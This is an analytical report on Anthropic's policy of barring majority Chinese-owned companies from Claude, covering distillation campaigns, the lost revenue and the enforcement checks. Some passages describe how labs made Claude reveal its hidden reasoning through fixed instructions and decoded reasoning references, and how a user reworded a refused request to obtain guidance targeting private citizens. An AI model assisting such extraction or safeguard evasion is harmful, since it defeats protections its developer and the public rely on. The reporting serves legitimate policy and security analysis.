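| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
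| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The rows cannot be added together because the two Alibaba periods overlap. Even so, at least 122 million of the Alibaba exchanges in the September total are not in the June total. Either the campaign continued after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba, or both.

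The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Training on this reasoning teaches a model how to reach an answer as well as what to say. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning from customers. According to its September report, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer, then used the transcripts to train Qwen. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to protect the reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which a customer's software can send back to continue the conversation. The two labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into full text.

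Anthropic said it identified the labs behind the February campaigns by matching internet addresses and technical details of the requests, in some cases with confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These claims are specific, and errors in them would be embarrassing, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

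OpenAI made a similar accusation on 12 February 2026, telling a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six Chinese developers. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). They also alleged that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train R1.

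The agencies' findings are not fully independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation. But the agencies did not just copy Anthropic's list of seven labs. They named StepFun, which is not on that list, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are.

### Replies and doubts

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time that paper published its own story. The story, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that developers throughout the industry use distillation. They do, as Anthropic had already conceded, but Anthropic's complaint is about copying a competitor's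 model covertly and without permission. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven labs.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The legal objection has some merit. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Using fake accounts breaks Anthropic's contract, and paying for them with stolen cards is a crime almost anywhere. It is much less clear whether training a model on answers someone has paid for is unlawful.

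Some critics questioned Anthropic's standing to complain. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a sceptical reaction online and among industry watchers. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Hypocrisy is a fair charge to put to Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot did what Anthropic alleged or whether a Chinese subsidiary is a security risk.

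It is harder to judge how much the copying matters. EconoTimes noted that the disclosures do not measure distillation's part in China's wider AI sector. The DeepSeek figure from February was 150,000 exchanges. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, a small amount next to the trillions a large model reads in its initial training. That comparison probably understates the effect, because teaching a model to reason takes far less text than teaching it language and facts. Anthropic wrote that in its own tests distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

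How much Chinese labs gained from American models affects the wider argument over American restrictions. In February Anthropic argued that people were wrong to treat the progress of Chinese labs as proof that chip export controls do not work, because much of that progress came from American models. An article on Just Security, a website on national security law, similarly argued that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If they are right, limiting access to Claude slows the Chinese labs down, but if the gains came mostly from good engineering, the labs would lose much less without Claude. The exchange counts show that the labs put a lot of effort into getting Claude's output, which suggests they thought it valuable, but they do not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it.

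Other critics accepted that the copying happened but doubted the remedy. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was pessimistic about stopping it. According to Caixin, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. It urged policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures and to avoid sweeping restrictions. The signatories have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells the chips that Chinese labs want and Meta publishes models that it trains with distillation. The letter was about distillation policy, not Anthropic's ownership rule, but its call for targeted measures applies to the rule as well.

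### How far distillation supports an ownership rule

The accused labs mostly used false identities to get access to Claude, so the rule did not keep them out. Critics can fairly say that it stops only companies that sign up under their own names.

The rule lets Anthropic close the account of an AI lab's foreign subsidiary as soon as it learns who the owner is, without having to prove what the owner did with Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax had set up a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent, probably to collect the conversations for training. The rule bars such a shell wherever it is registered, but Anthropic has to discover the owner first.

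The distillation premise applies to few of the barred companies. It is a reason to refuse Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and other companies that train large models, along with their subsidiaries. A Chinese-owned hotel chain or shipping company does not train a competitor to Claude and could do little with the transcripts except sell them. For most of the companies the rule bars, the case depends on the premises about compulsion and military use, which have less evidence to support them.

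### Majority ownership as a proxy for control

A company can be majority-owned from China and still be run quite independently. The general sentence about control extends the rule to investors with smaller stakes, but nothing in the September post exempts a majority-owned company that is run independently. The rule also bars companies such as the British family's hotel, whose owners have no connection with an authoritarian government, although the premises of the security case concern only authoritarian states.

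The best defence of a crude ownership test is that Anthropic cannot run a better one for hundreds of thousands of business customers. It cannot subpoena a shareholders' agreement, and many customers buy through a cloud provider. A customer can usually check for itself whether it meets a threshold of just over half. The Treasury, which has far greater powers, also uses a share of ownership for its sanctions. These reasons support using the threshold as a starting point, but they do not explain why there should be no way to contest the result. An exporter affected by the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule could apply for a licence, but Anthropic mentioned no equivalent in its post.

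### The game studio and the defence contractor

Tencent wholly owns Riot Games, the Los Angeles studio that makes League of Legends. As worded, the rule bars Riot's programmers from using Claude, just as it bars the overseas office of a Chinese missile manufacturer. It is hard to think of a likely way for a game's character designs to reach an intelligence agency. A rule based on use or on the particular customer would treat the two companies differently.

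Anthropic could answer that it sells the same general-purpose tool to both. A customer can use an account to write game dialogue one day and surveillance software the next, and Anthropic may not notice the change, especially if the customer buys through a cloud provider. Even when Anthropic can see the full conversations, Claude's built-in restrictions do not always work. In one of the police cases, according to Anthropic, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, but the user reworded the request and got guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police control.

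The biology cases also support sometimes deciding by who is asking. Anthropic found that a filter could not reliably tell a drug researcher from someone developing a poison, because their questions look alike, and concluded that it would need "account and institutional signals" to decide whom to trust. But that is a reason to learn about the institution, and majority ownership is a very coarse guide to it. A check that identified a military laboratory could also identify a game studio. For advanced biology, Anthropic proposed programmes that admit trusted users, and it could in principle offer something similar to low-risk companies with Chinese owners. Such a programme would be expensive to run, and a determined intelligence service might get a front company through it.

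The game studio is also a less clear-cut example than it looks, because the Pentagon put the studio's parent, Tencent, on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called the listing a mistake. Alibaba joined the list in June 2026 and is challenging the decision, Freifeld reported. Someone who trusts the Pentagon's judgement will see less difference between Tencent and a defence contractor, though the studio's own work is the same whether or not the listing is right.

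### Commercial advantage and national security

In the last premise, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies could use Claude to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic. A Chinese developer that makes a cheaper coding assistant takes customers from Anthropic and may benefit everyone who buys coding assistants, but it is not obviously a threat to national security. By putting distillation and competition in the same sentence as a security warning, Anthropic made it easy for critics such as Tian to describe the whole policy as protection for a market leader.

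Anthropic made a better security argument in February 2026. American developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model copied from one of theirs is unlikely to inherit those refusals. If the copier then publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without that protection. In September Anthropic added that, in its own research, a model distilled from a stronger one could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contained little about either subject. On this account, a distilled model can be dangerous even if its developer only wanted a better product.

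Anthropic's evidence about Zhipu fits that argument. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect an American model's solutions to them. It tried Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model. Zhipu specifically sought hacking skills, which have an obvious security use.

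The rule also costs Anthropic sales, which suggests that it is not purely self-interested. If Anthropic had only wanted to stop competitors from copying Claude, it could have barred AI developers and kept the hotels and carmakers as paying customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technology sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government noted when the rule came out, and he pressed the point harder after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. A belief that China must not catch up in AI and a commercial interest in slowing Chinese competitors would lead to much the same policy, and both may well have played a part. The motive matters less than whether the rule works, and critics argue that the rule could backfire by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic models.

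## The revenue Anthropic gave up

The only estimate of the rule's cost at the time came from the anonymous executive who briefed the Financial Times. In *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, he put the effect on Anthropic's global revenues in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic gave no figure in its own post. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) both took the figure from the Financial Times.

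### What the estimate leaves open

The executive did not say what period his figure covered. Companies usually talk about revenue by the year, so he probably meant $100 million to $300 million a year, if "low hundreds" means at most $300 million. If he meant only the last four months of 2025, the same words would imply $300 million to $900 million a year, or up to 18% of the company's revenue at the time. Few people would call that low, so the yearly reading is much more likely.

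He probably counted sales through cloud providers, since he spoke of global revenues and the rule covers cloud customers. But Anthropic knew much less about those customers, and would have had to guess who owned them or ask the cloud providers. Even among direct customers, it could count only those whose owners it had identified. The estimate would leave out a shell company that hid its Chinese parent, and that company would probably have kept paying Anthropic.

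The least clear point is whether the executive's figure includes growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in eight months. If he was describing what Chinese-owned customers were spending in August 2025, the loss over the following year would be a good deal larger than his figure. If he was forecasting the following year, those customers may have been spending well under $100 million when Anthropic cut them off.

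The estimate is vague, but it gives the best available idea of how much Chinese-owned companies were using Claude, since nobody has published a count of the subsidiaries. Anthropic defined a large account as one worth more than $100,000 a year at its current rate of spending. Between 1,000 and 3,000 accounts worth $100,000 each would produce $100 million to $300 million a year. Ten companies spending $20 million each would also fall within that range.

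Most of the lost revenue probably came from ordinary use, including by engineers at the AI labs themselves, rather than from distillation. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic later alleged, Alibaba's in 2026, involved about 151 million exchanges. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, all charged at Sonnet 4's 2025 output price of $15 per million, they would have brought in about $4.5 million. Coding requests can carry far more text, but ten times as much would have brought in only $45 million, well short of a loss in the hundreds of millions.

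### The arithmetic for August 2025

Anthropic's run-rate revenue in August 2025 was just over $5 billion. Set against that figure, the loss is

$100 million ÷ $5,000 million = 2%, and $300 million ÷ $5,000 million = 6%.

The estimated loss is a larger share of Anthropic's actual revenue, because run-rate revenue runs ahead of actual revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, over 14 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was therefore about $0.8 billion, or $3.3 billion annualized, and the estimated loss is 3% to 9% of that annualized figure.

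Either way, Anthropic could afford the loss. By 21 October its run-rate revenue had reached $7 billion, up about $2 billion in roughly two months. At that pace, Anthropic could replace $300 million in about ten days.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI at international firms in China, expected the rule to have little immediate effect. He told AFP, in a report carried by TRT World, that American providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that the companies concerned had been choosing local AI. His point is sound for companies inside China but applies less well to the foreign subsidiaries the rule targeted. If every such company had already switched to a local model, Anthropic would not have had hundreds of millions in revenue to lose.

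### The same loss against 2026 revenue

The original figure is small compared with Anthropic's revenue in 2026. Run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Bloomberg put it above $65 billion at the end of July.

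The table extends the estimate in two ways. In one, the barred customers would have kept spending $100 million to $300 million a year. In the other, their spending would have grown as fast as other customers' and stayed at 2% to 6% of the total.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Fixed loss of $100–300 million, as a share | Loss if it stayed at 2–6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $5 billion | 2–6% | $100–300 million |
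| October 2025 | $7 billion | 1.4–4.3% | $140–420 million |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1–3.3% | $180–540 million |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | 0.3–1% | $0.6–1.8 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2–0.6% | $0.9–2.8 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.2–0.5% | $1.3–3.9 billion |

Actual sales lead to a similar estimate. Anthropic's prospectus put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion, according to Sing Tao Daily's *史上最大IPO？* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Between 2% and 6% of revenue for those nine months would be roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion.

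The truth probably lies between the two columns. Demand for coding tools drove much of Anthropic's growth, and Chinese technology companies employ many programmers, so their spending would probably have grown. But Chinese models improved and cost less, and The Decoder expected in 2025 that Chinese companies would keep relying on them. Some companies would have left Claude without the ban, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how many, and Anthropic may not know either.

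### How Amodei has described the sacrifice

Dario Amodei has mentioned the lost revenue at least twice, both times while defending Anthropic's reputation in Washington. The earlier mention was in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which responded to what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions. He wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to companies controlled from China, "forgoing significant short-term revenue". He used this to rebut the argument that state AI laws, which Anthropic had supported in California, would give China the lead. He argued that the real danger was selling American chips to Chinese data centres.

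Amodei gave a figure for the lost revenue four months later, during a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. On 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the exceptions. As evidence that Anthropic defended American interests at its own expense, he wrote that it had chosen "to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

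Amodei's "several hundred million" sounds like more than the executive's "low hundreds of millions". The difference could just be loose wording, especially in a statement meant to persuade. It could also reflect growth, since a loss that stayed at 2% to 6% of revenue would have been $180 million to $540 million a year by the end of 2025. Or Amodei may have been adding up the losses since September. Neither he nor the executive specified a period, so his figure confirms little more than the order of magnitude.

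Amodei's description of the customers also doesn't exactly match the rule, which bars companies whether or not they have any connection to the Communist Party. He wrote that the Pentagon had designated some of the companies as Chinese military companies. That fits Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list at the time, but it would not fit a hotel or a toy maker, and he was presumably counting revenue from some companies like those.

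### China in the share-offering documents

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). American law requires a company to warn investors in such a filing about what could go wrong. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, goes through the warnings that concern China.

Anthropic warned that future orders, laws or regulations could prevent it from serving customers linked to China, and could require it to add technical controls on access. Either would shrink its market. It also warned that China might respond with its own limits on American models. The first warning is odd because Anthropic had already turned away most of these customers voluntarily. Under a government ban, it would mainly lose customers its own rule still allows, such as companies with a minority Chinese shareholder. Competitors without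 such a rule would lose considerably more business, so a ban might even help Anthropic by removing their advantage.

Anthropic disclosed that its measures for complying with export controls had not always been effective, that it had reported some violations to the authorities itself, and that third parties had got around its controls. It also warned that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology, or appearing to fail, could lead to regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business. It wrote that others had tried to copy its models through distillation, by both permitted and unpermitted means.

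Given these disclosures, an undetected Chinese-owned customer that was a small gain for Anthropic as a private company in 2025 becomes a possible violation that it may have to explain to regulators and investors as it prepares to list its shares. This lends some weight to the Russian report that Anthropic wanted to remove such customers before listing, but does not confirm it.

New shareholders will bear part of the cost of the rule but will have little power to change it, since they would have to persuade the people who adopted it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most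 other matters.

Several banks handling Anthropic's IPO also refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing American rules on the arms trade, according to a Bloomberg report in Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026). This restriction was separate from the ownership rule and probably cost Anthropic very little, because investors wanted about six times as many shares as were on offer.

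### What offsets the loss

Anthropic lost less profit than revenue, because it also stopped paying for the computers that served those customers. Mowshowitz cited an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, $300 million in sales would leave $33 million in profit. The real loss would be larger, since research and most salaries cost the same with or without those customers, but still well below $300 million.

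Anthropic may not have lost the revenue for long if it was short of computing capacity and could sell the freed capacity to other customers. There is good evidence of a shortage in 2026. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the company had reportedly agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing power and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud. Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. The evidence for September 2025 is weaker. Anthropic said then that it would use part of its new funding to expand capacity for growing demand from businesses, which suggests that capacity was tight. It is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that Anthropic resold the capacity the barred companies had been using.

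Some of the barred companies also kept paying. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant Financial and ByteDance had continued to access Claude, partly through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. How much of the estimated loss Anthropic recovered this way is unknown.

The case that Anthropic gained politically is the weakest. The executive said Anthropic wanted to draw attention to a "significant problem", and American agencies did take up its complaints about distillation a year later. But Amodei cited the revenue Anthropic had given up in February 2026, and this did not protect the company. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

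Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a California federal court on 9 March, stated that agencies were cancelling contracts and that private contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars were in doubt. The dispute with Washington threatened to cost Anthropic about as much as cutting off Chinese customers. The government might have treated Anthropic worse without the rule, but nothing on record supports that.

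Government contracts could not have made up for the lost revenue. They bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, according to a Reuters account of its IPO filing carried in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic IPO丨招股書:政府態度或損害客戶關係*. Anthropic's largest known military agreement, worth $200 million over two years, dates from July 2025, before the rule, so it cannot have been a reward for it. The company's political position was also still fragile, as the filing warned investors that its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

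### What adds to the loss

The executive conceded that Anthropic would lose some business to rivals, at least some of which kept selling to Chinese-owned companies. He did not name the rivals or estimate how much business they would gain. The loss to rivals is the only other documented cost, and his figure for lost revenue may already include it.

The estimate would not include the harm to Anthropic when competitors gain its customers. When a Singapore subsidiary moves its programmers from Claude to another company's coding tool, that company gets the fees, the feedback and a customer who may recommend the tool to others. Anthropic cares about its position relative to its rivals as well as its own sales, so losing $100 million in sales to a rival hurts it more than losing the same amount with no rival gaining it. Chinese developers could gain in the same way if the barred companies choose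 their models.

Anthropic probably also loses some customers that the rule does not bar. A start-up with a 30% Tencent stake is most likely eligible, but its founders may not want to build their product on a service that could cut them off if Tencent buys more shares. A software company that sells to Chinese-owned clients may prefer a model it can offer to all of them. An estimate based on the accounts Anthropic closed would miss both kinds of company, and there is no public evidence of how many went elsewhere.

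## How Anthropic enforces the rule

Particle News' *Anthropic expands ban to block majority-owned Chinese and other restricted-region firms* noted that Anthropic announced the ownership rule without explaining how it would find out who owned a customer. Customers face several checks between signing up and losing an account, but most only help Anthropic work out where the user is.

| Check | What Anthropic can learn | Evidence about ownership |
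|---|---|---|
| Phone number and internet address | Roughly where the user is | None |
| Payment card and billing address | Which country the card comes from | None |
| Time zone and network settings | Whether the computer is set up for China, and sometimes whose network it uses | Occasionally |
| Identity check on a person | Name and nationality | Almost none |
| Business check | Legal name, address and registration number | Yes, if the company register lists shareholders |
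| Cloud provider's sign-up questions | Company name and website, or billing country | Only if the name gives it away |

### Sign-up and payment

The sign-up checks do more to keep out individuals in China than companies owned from there. The Shenzhen robot maker's subsidiary could easily sign up with its Singapore phone numbers, internet connection and bank card, while a student in Shanghai would have to borrow or fake all of these.

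It is unclear how strictly Anthropic checks payments. Carlini's *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing* (July 2026) listed restrictions on payment systems among the company's measures. But Yuan's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude account closures published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported in October that Claude's payment page had started to offer UnionPay, the main Chinese card network, and to list China as a billing region. Banks outside China also issue UnionPay cards, and listing an option does not prove that Anthropic accepts the payment.

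### Signs in the traffic

Once a customer is using Claude, Anthropic can check what the customer told it against data from the connection. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were still using Claude and reported that Anthropic was tightening its controls. Free Press Journal, summarising the story, wrote that Anthropic was monitoring signs such as the time zone on a user's computer. Carlini also listed the method of connection and the network configuration. Anthropic was targeting transfer stations (中转站) too, the Chinese trade name for unauthorised resellers that relay requests from China through accounts held abroad.

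The time zone is useful because a VPN does not change it. Ant Financial's employees reached Claude through a company intranet connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, so their requests probably appeared to come from Singapore. A laptop in Hangzhou would still be set to Shanghai time. Singapore and Shanghai have the same time all year, but a computer also stores the name of its zone, which is different for each city.

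Anyone who knows about this check can change the setting in a few seconds. The check can also raise suspicion about the wrong person, such as an engineer at a German-owned firm in Singapore who has just come back from a month in Shanghai.

Anthropic examines what customers ask as well as how they connect. In October 2026, according to Yuan's summary, it described a system for detecting distillation. A two-stage classifier sorts requests into suspicious and ordinary ones, and Anthropic put its false alarm rate below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 10,000 false alarms in ten million ordinary requests. Anthropic said it might limit or close accounts that kept trying to extract Claude's reasoning, which is safer than acting on a single request that could be a false alarm.

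Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they started. Less than four hours after Anthropic published the description, a Chinese AI blogger pointed out that ordinary users could also learn from it how to avoid a ban.

The system can catch a Chinese lab that uses a false name, which the ownership rule cannot do by itself. But it would also catch a German lab that copied Claude, and it would miss a Chinese-owned hotel that used Claude to answer emails.

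### The hidden marker in Claude Code

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code secretly marked some requests that appeared to be connected to China. The Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thereallo inspected a copy of the program and published a separate analysis, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, on 30 June 2026.

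Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but users can change a setting to send them to another address. Companies use the setting for their own internal gateways, and resellers use it for their relays. The hidden code did nothing unless a user had changed the setting. According to Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained*, it never ran for the large majority of users who connected to Anthropic directly.

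If the requests went elsewhere, the code checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two that computers list for mainland China. It also compared the name of the server receiving the requests with about 147 web domains and 11 keywords for AI labs. The domains included those of Chinese companies, cloud services and AI labs, as well as resellers' gateways.

Claude Code then recorded the result in a line of its instructions to the model, which begins "Today's date is". It changed the format of the date and replaced the apostrophe with a nearly identical character. Users could not see the difference, but Anthropic could detect it. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is known as steganography. Anthropic probably used it because a relay replaces the user's internet address with its own but usually passes on the text of the request.

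This was one of the few automatic checks that could point to ownership. If a Chinese AI lab's staff in Singapore had sent requests through a gateway on the lab's web domain, the marker could have flagged the requests even though the staff's clocks were set to Singapore time.

Anthropic had disguised the lists with a simple cipher, so a search of the program's text would not show them. It had also left the feature out of the release notes for version 2.1.91, which introduced it on 2 April. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called it "an experiment we launched in March" that was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since added stronger safeguards and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time. He promised to remove it in the next day's release.

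Shihipar's account fits the code, which ran only on connections where a reseller might be involved. Secrecy also made sense because a reseller who knew about the marker could remove it. LegitMichel777 called the secret transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read a programmer's files and run commands, so its users have to trust Anthropic not to collect information secretly. The same critic argued that skilled attackers could easily get around the check. If so, Anthropic lost some of that trust for a tool that would mostly have caught careless resellers and companies with little to hide. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code after the discovery, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*.

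Some accounts made the feature sound broader than it was. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, said the feature detected users in China or those using Chinese proxies, but did not mention that it stayed inactive on direct connections. A programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN and an ordinary subscription would not have triggered it.

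### Identity and business checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. Persona Identities, a San Francisco company, collects the images for Anthropic. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* required the physical document and excluded scans, digital IDs and employee badges.

Anthropic described the triggers for ID checks only in general terms, saying users might be asked to verify their identity when using "certain capabilities", during routine platform checks, or because of other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes was more specific, reporting that access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale of Claude can lead to a check. In June, Shihipar said the checks applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not closed, and gave them a way to appeal. Miami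 Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* pointed out that the company's own wording allowed much broader use, but did not establish how often Anthropic used that wider power.

An identity check is a poor way to find out who owns a company. The passport of an office manager at a Singapore subsidiary shows her name and nationality, but not that the parent company is in Shenzhen. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* made the related point that, for large customers, an account check may identify the person who signed the contract but not the person using the account.

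After the June 2026 export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

A later version of Anthropic's help page added a business check, which is better suited to the ownership rule. Someone acting for an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID. Anthropic can use the number to look the company up in a public register. Singapore's register shows a company's shareholders, so a wholly owned subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm would be easy to spot.

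Owners are harder to trace if the shareholder is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, where the public register does not list owners. The page did not ask for the names of shareholders or a parent company, and Anthropic wrote that it was introducing the checks only for "a few use cases". Anthropic has some contractual power to ask for more. Its terms for schools, which repeat much of the commercial contract, require the customer to cooperate with requests to verify its identity and how it uses Claude.

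### Passports that passed and passports that failed

The written rule is based on location and control, but in October and November 2026 some users reported that they seemed to have lost their accounts because of their nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported region, on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work. Anthropic closed his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription, and gave no explanation.

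Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar closures. One in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of breaches of its usage policy, and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not specify any breach. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently established that the letter was genuine, or that nationality alone had caused any of the closures.

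Subscribers who showed Chinese passports in identity checks had mixed results. EconoTimes reported that one passed a check but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then lost the account after a second check on 12 November. Others kept using Claude. By 12 November Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or resulting account closures, so outsiders cannot tell which result was more common.

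Anthropic did not comment to Meduza on the complaints, so any explanation is partly a guess. The company may treat a Russian passport as evidence that the holder lives in Russia unless another document shows otherwise. That would fit Meduza's observation that the closures affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. It would also make the check unreliable, since a passport records citizenship and the rule depends on where a person is.

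The passport might also have mattered less than the users thought. If Anthropic mostly checks accounts it already suspects, many of the people it checks will have used a VPN or shared an account, and some would have lost access whatever they uploaded. Users in Russia who connected through VPNs had already reported closures in early October. The New Zealand subscriber's account stayed open until he uploaded the passport, which counts against this explanation in his case, but completing the check may have prompted Anthropic to act on suspicions it already had.

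If Anthropic did close accounts for citizenship alone, it shut out people its rule allows, including some who may have left Russia or China to get away from the governments Anthropic worries about. Such a policy would also be easy to evade, because sellers in China were already recruiting stand-ins to pass the checks, according to SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026).

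### Cloud providers and customers as gatekeepers

A company that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft avoids many of Anthropic's own checks, because the cloud provider signs it up and bills it. The ownership rule still applies, as The Decoder reported in 2025, but Anthropic depends heavily on the cloud provider to notice a breach. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it works with its partners to identify and close accounts that break its policies.

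The providers would have learned little about a customer's ownership from their published requirements. In late 2025, Amazon's documentation required a company to submit a form with its name, website, industry and intended users before it first used Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft, which added Claude to its Foundry service that November, required a paid subscription billed in a country where Anthropic sells. Google's customers accepted Anthropic's (2024) terms for Vertex, which predate the ownership rule and limited only where customers could use Claude.

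A provider might recognise the name of a ByteDance subsidiary on a form, but would be much less likely to recognise the robot maker's. A Singapore billing address would satisfy Microsoft's requirement regardless of who owned the company. Some of the Chinese companies in the Financial Times' July report had used Microsoft's cloud.

The cloud providers could probably identify many of their large Chinese-owned customers by searching their sales records. But they earn money from every request those customers send. Amazon and Google have a reason to help Anthropic because both are large investors in it, though neither has published figures on customers it refused under the rule.

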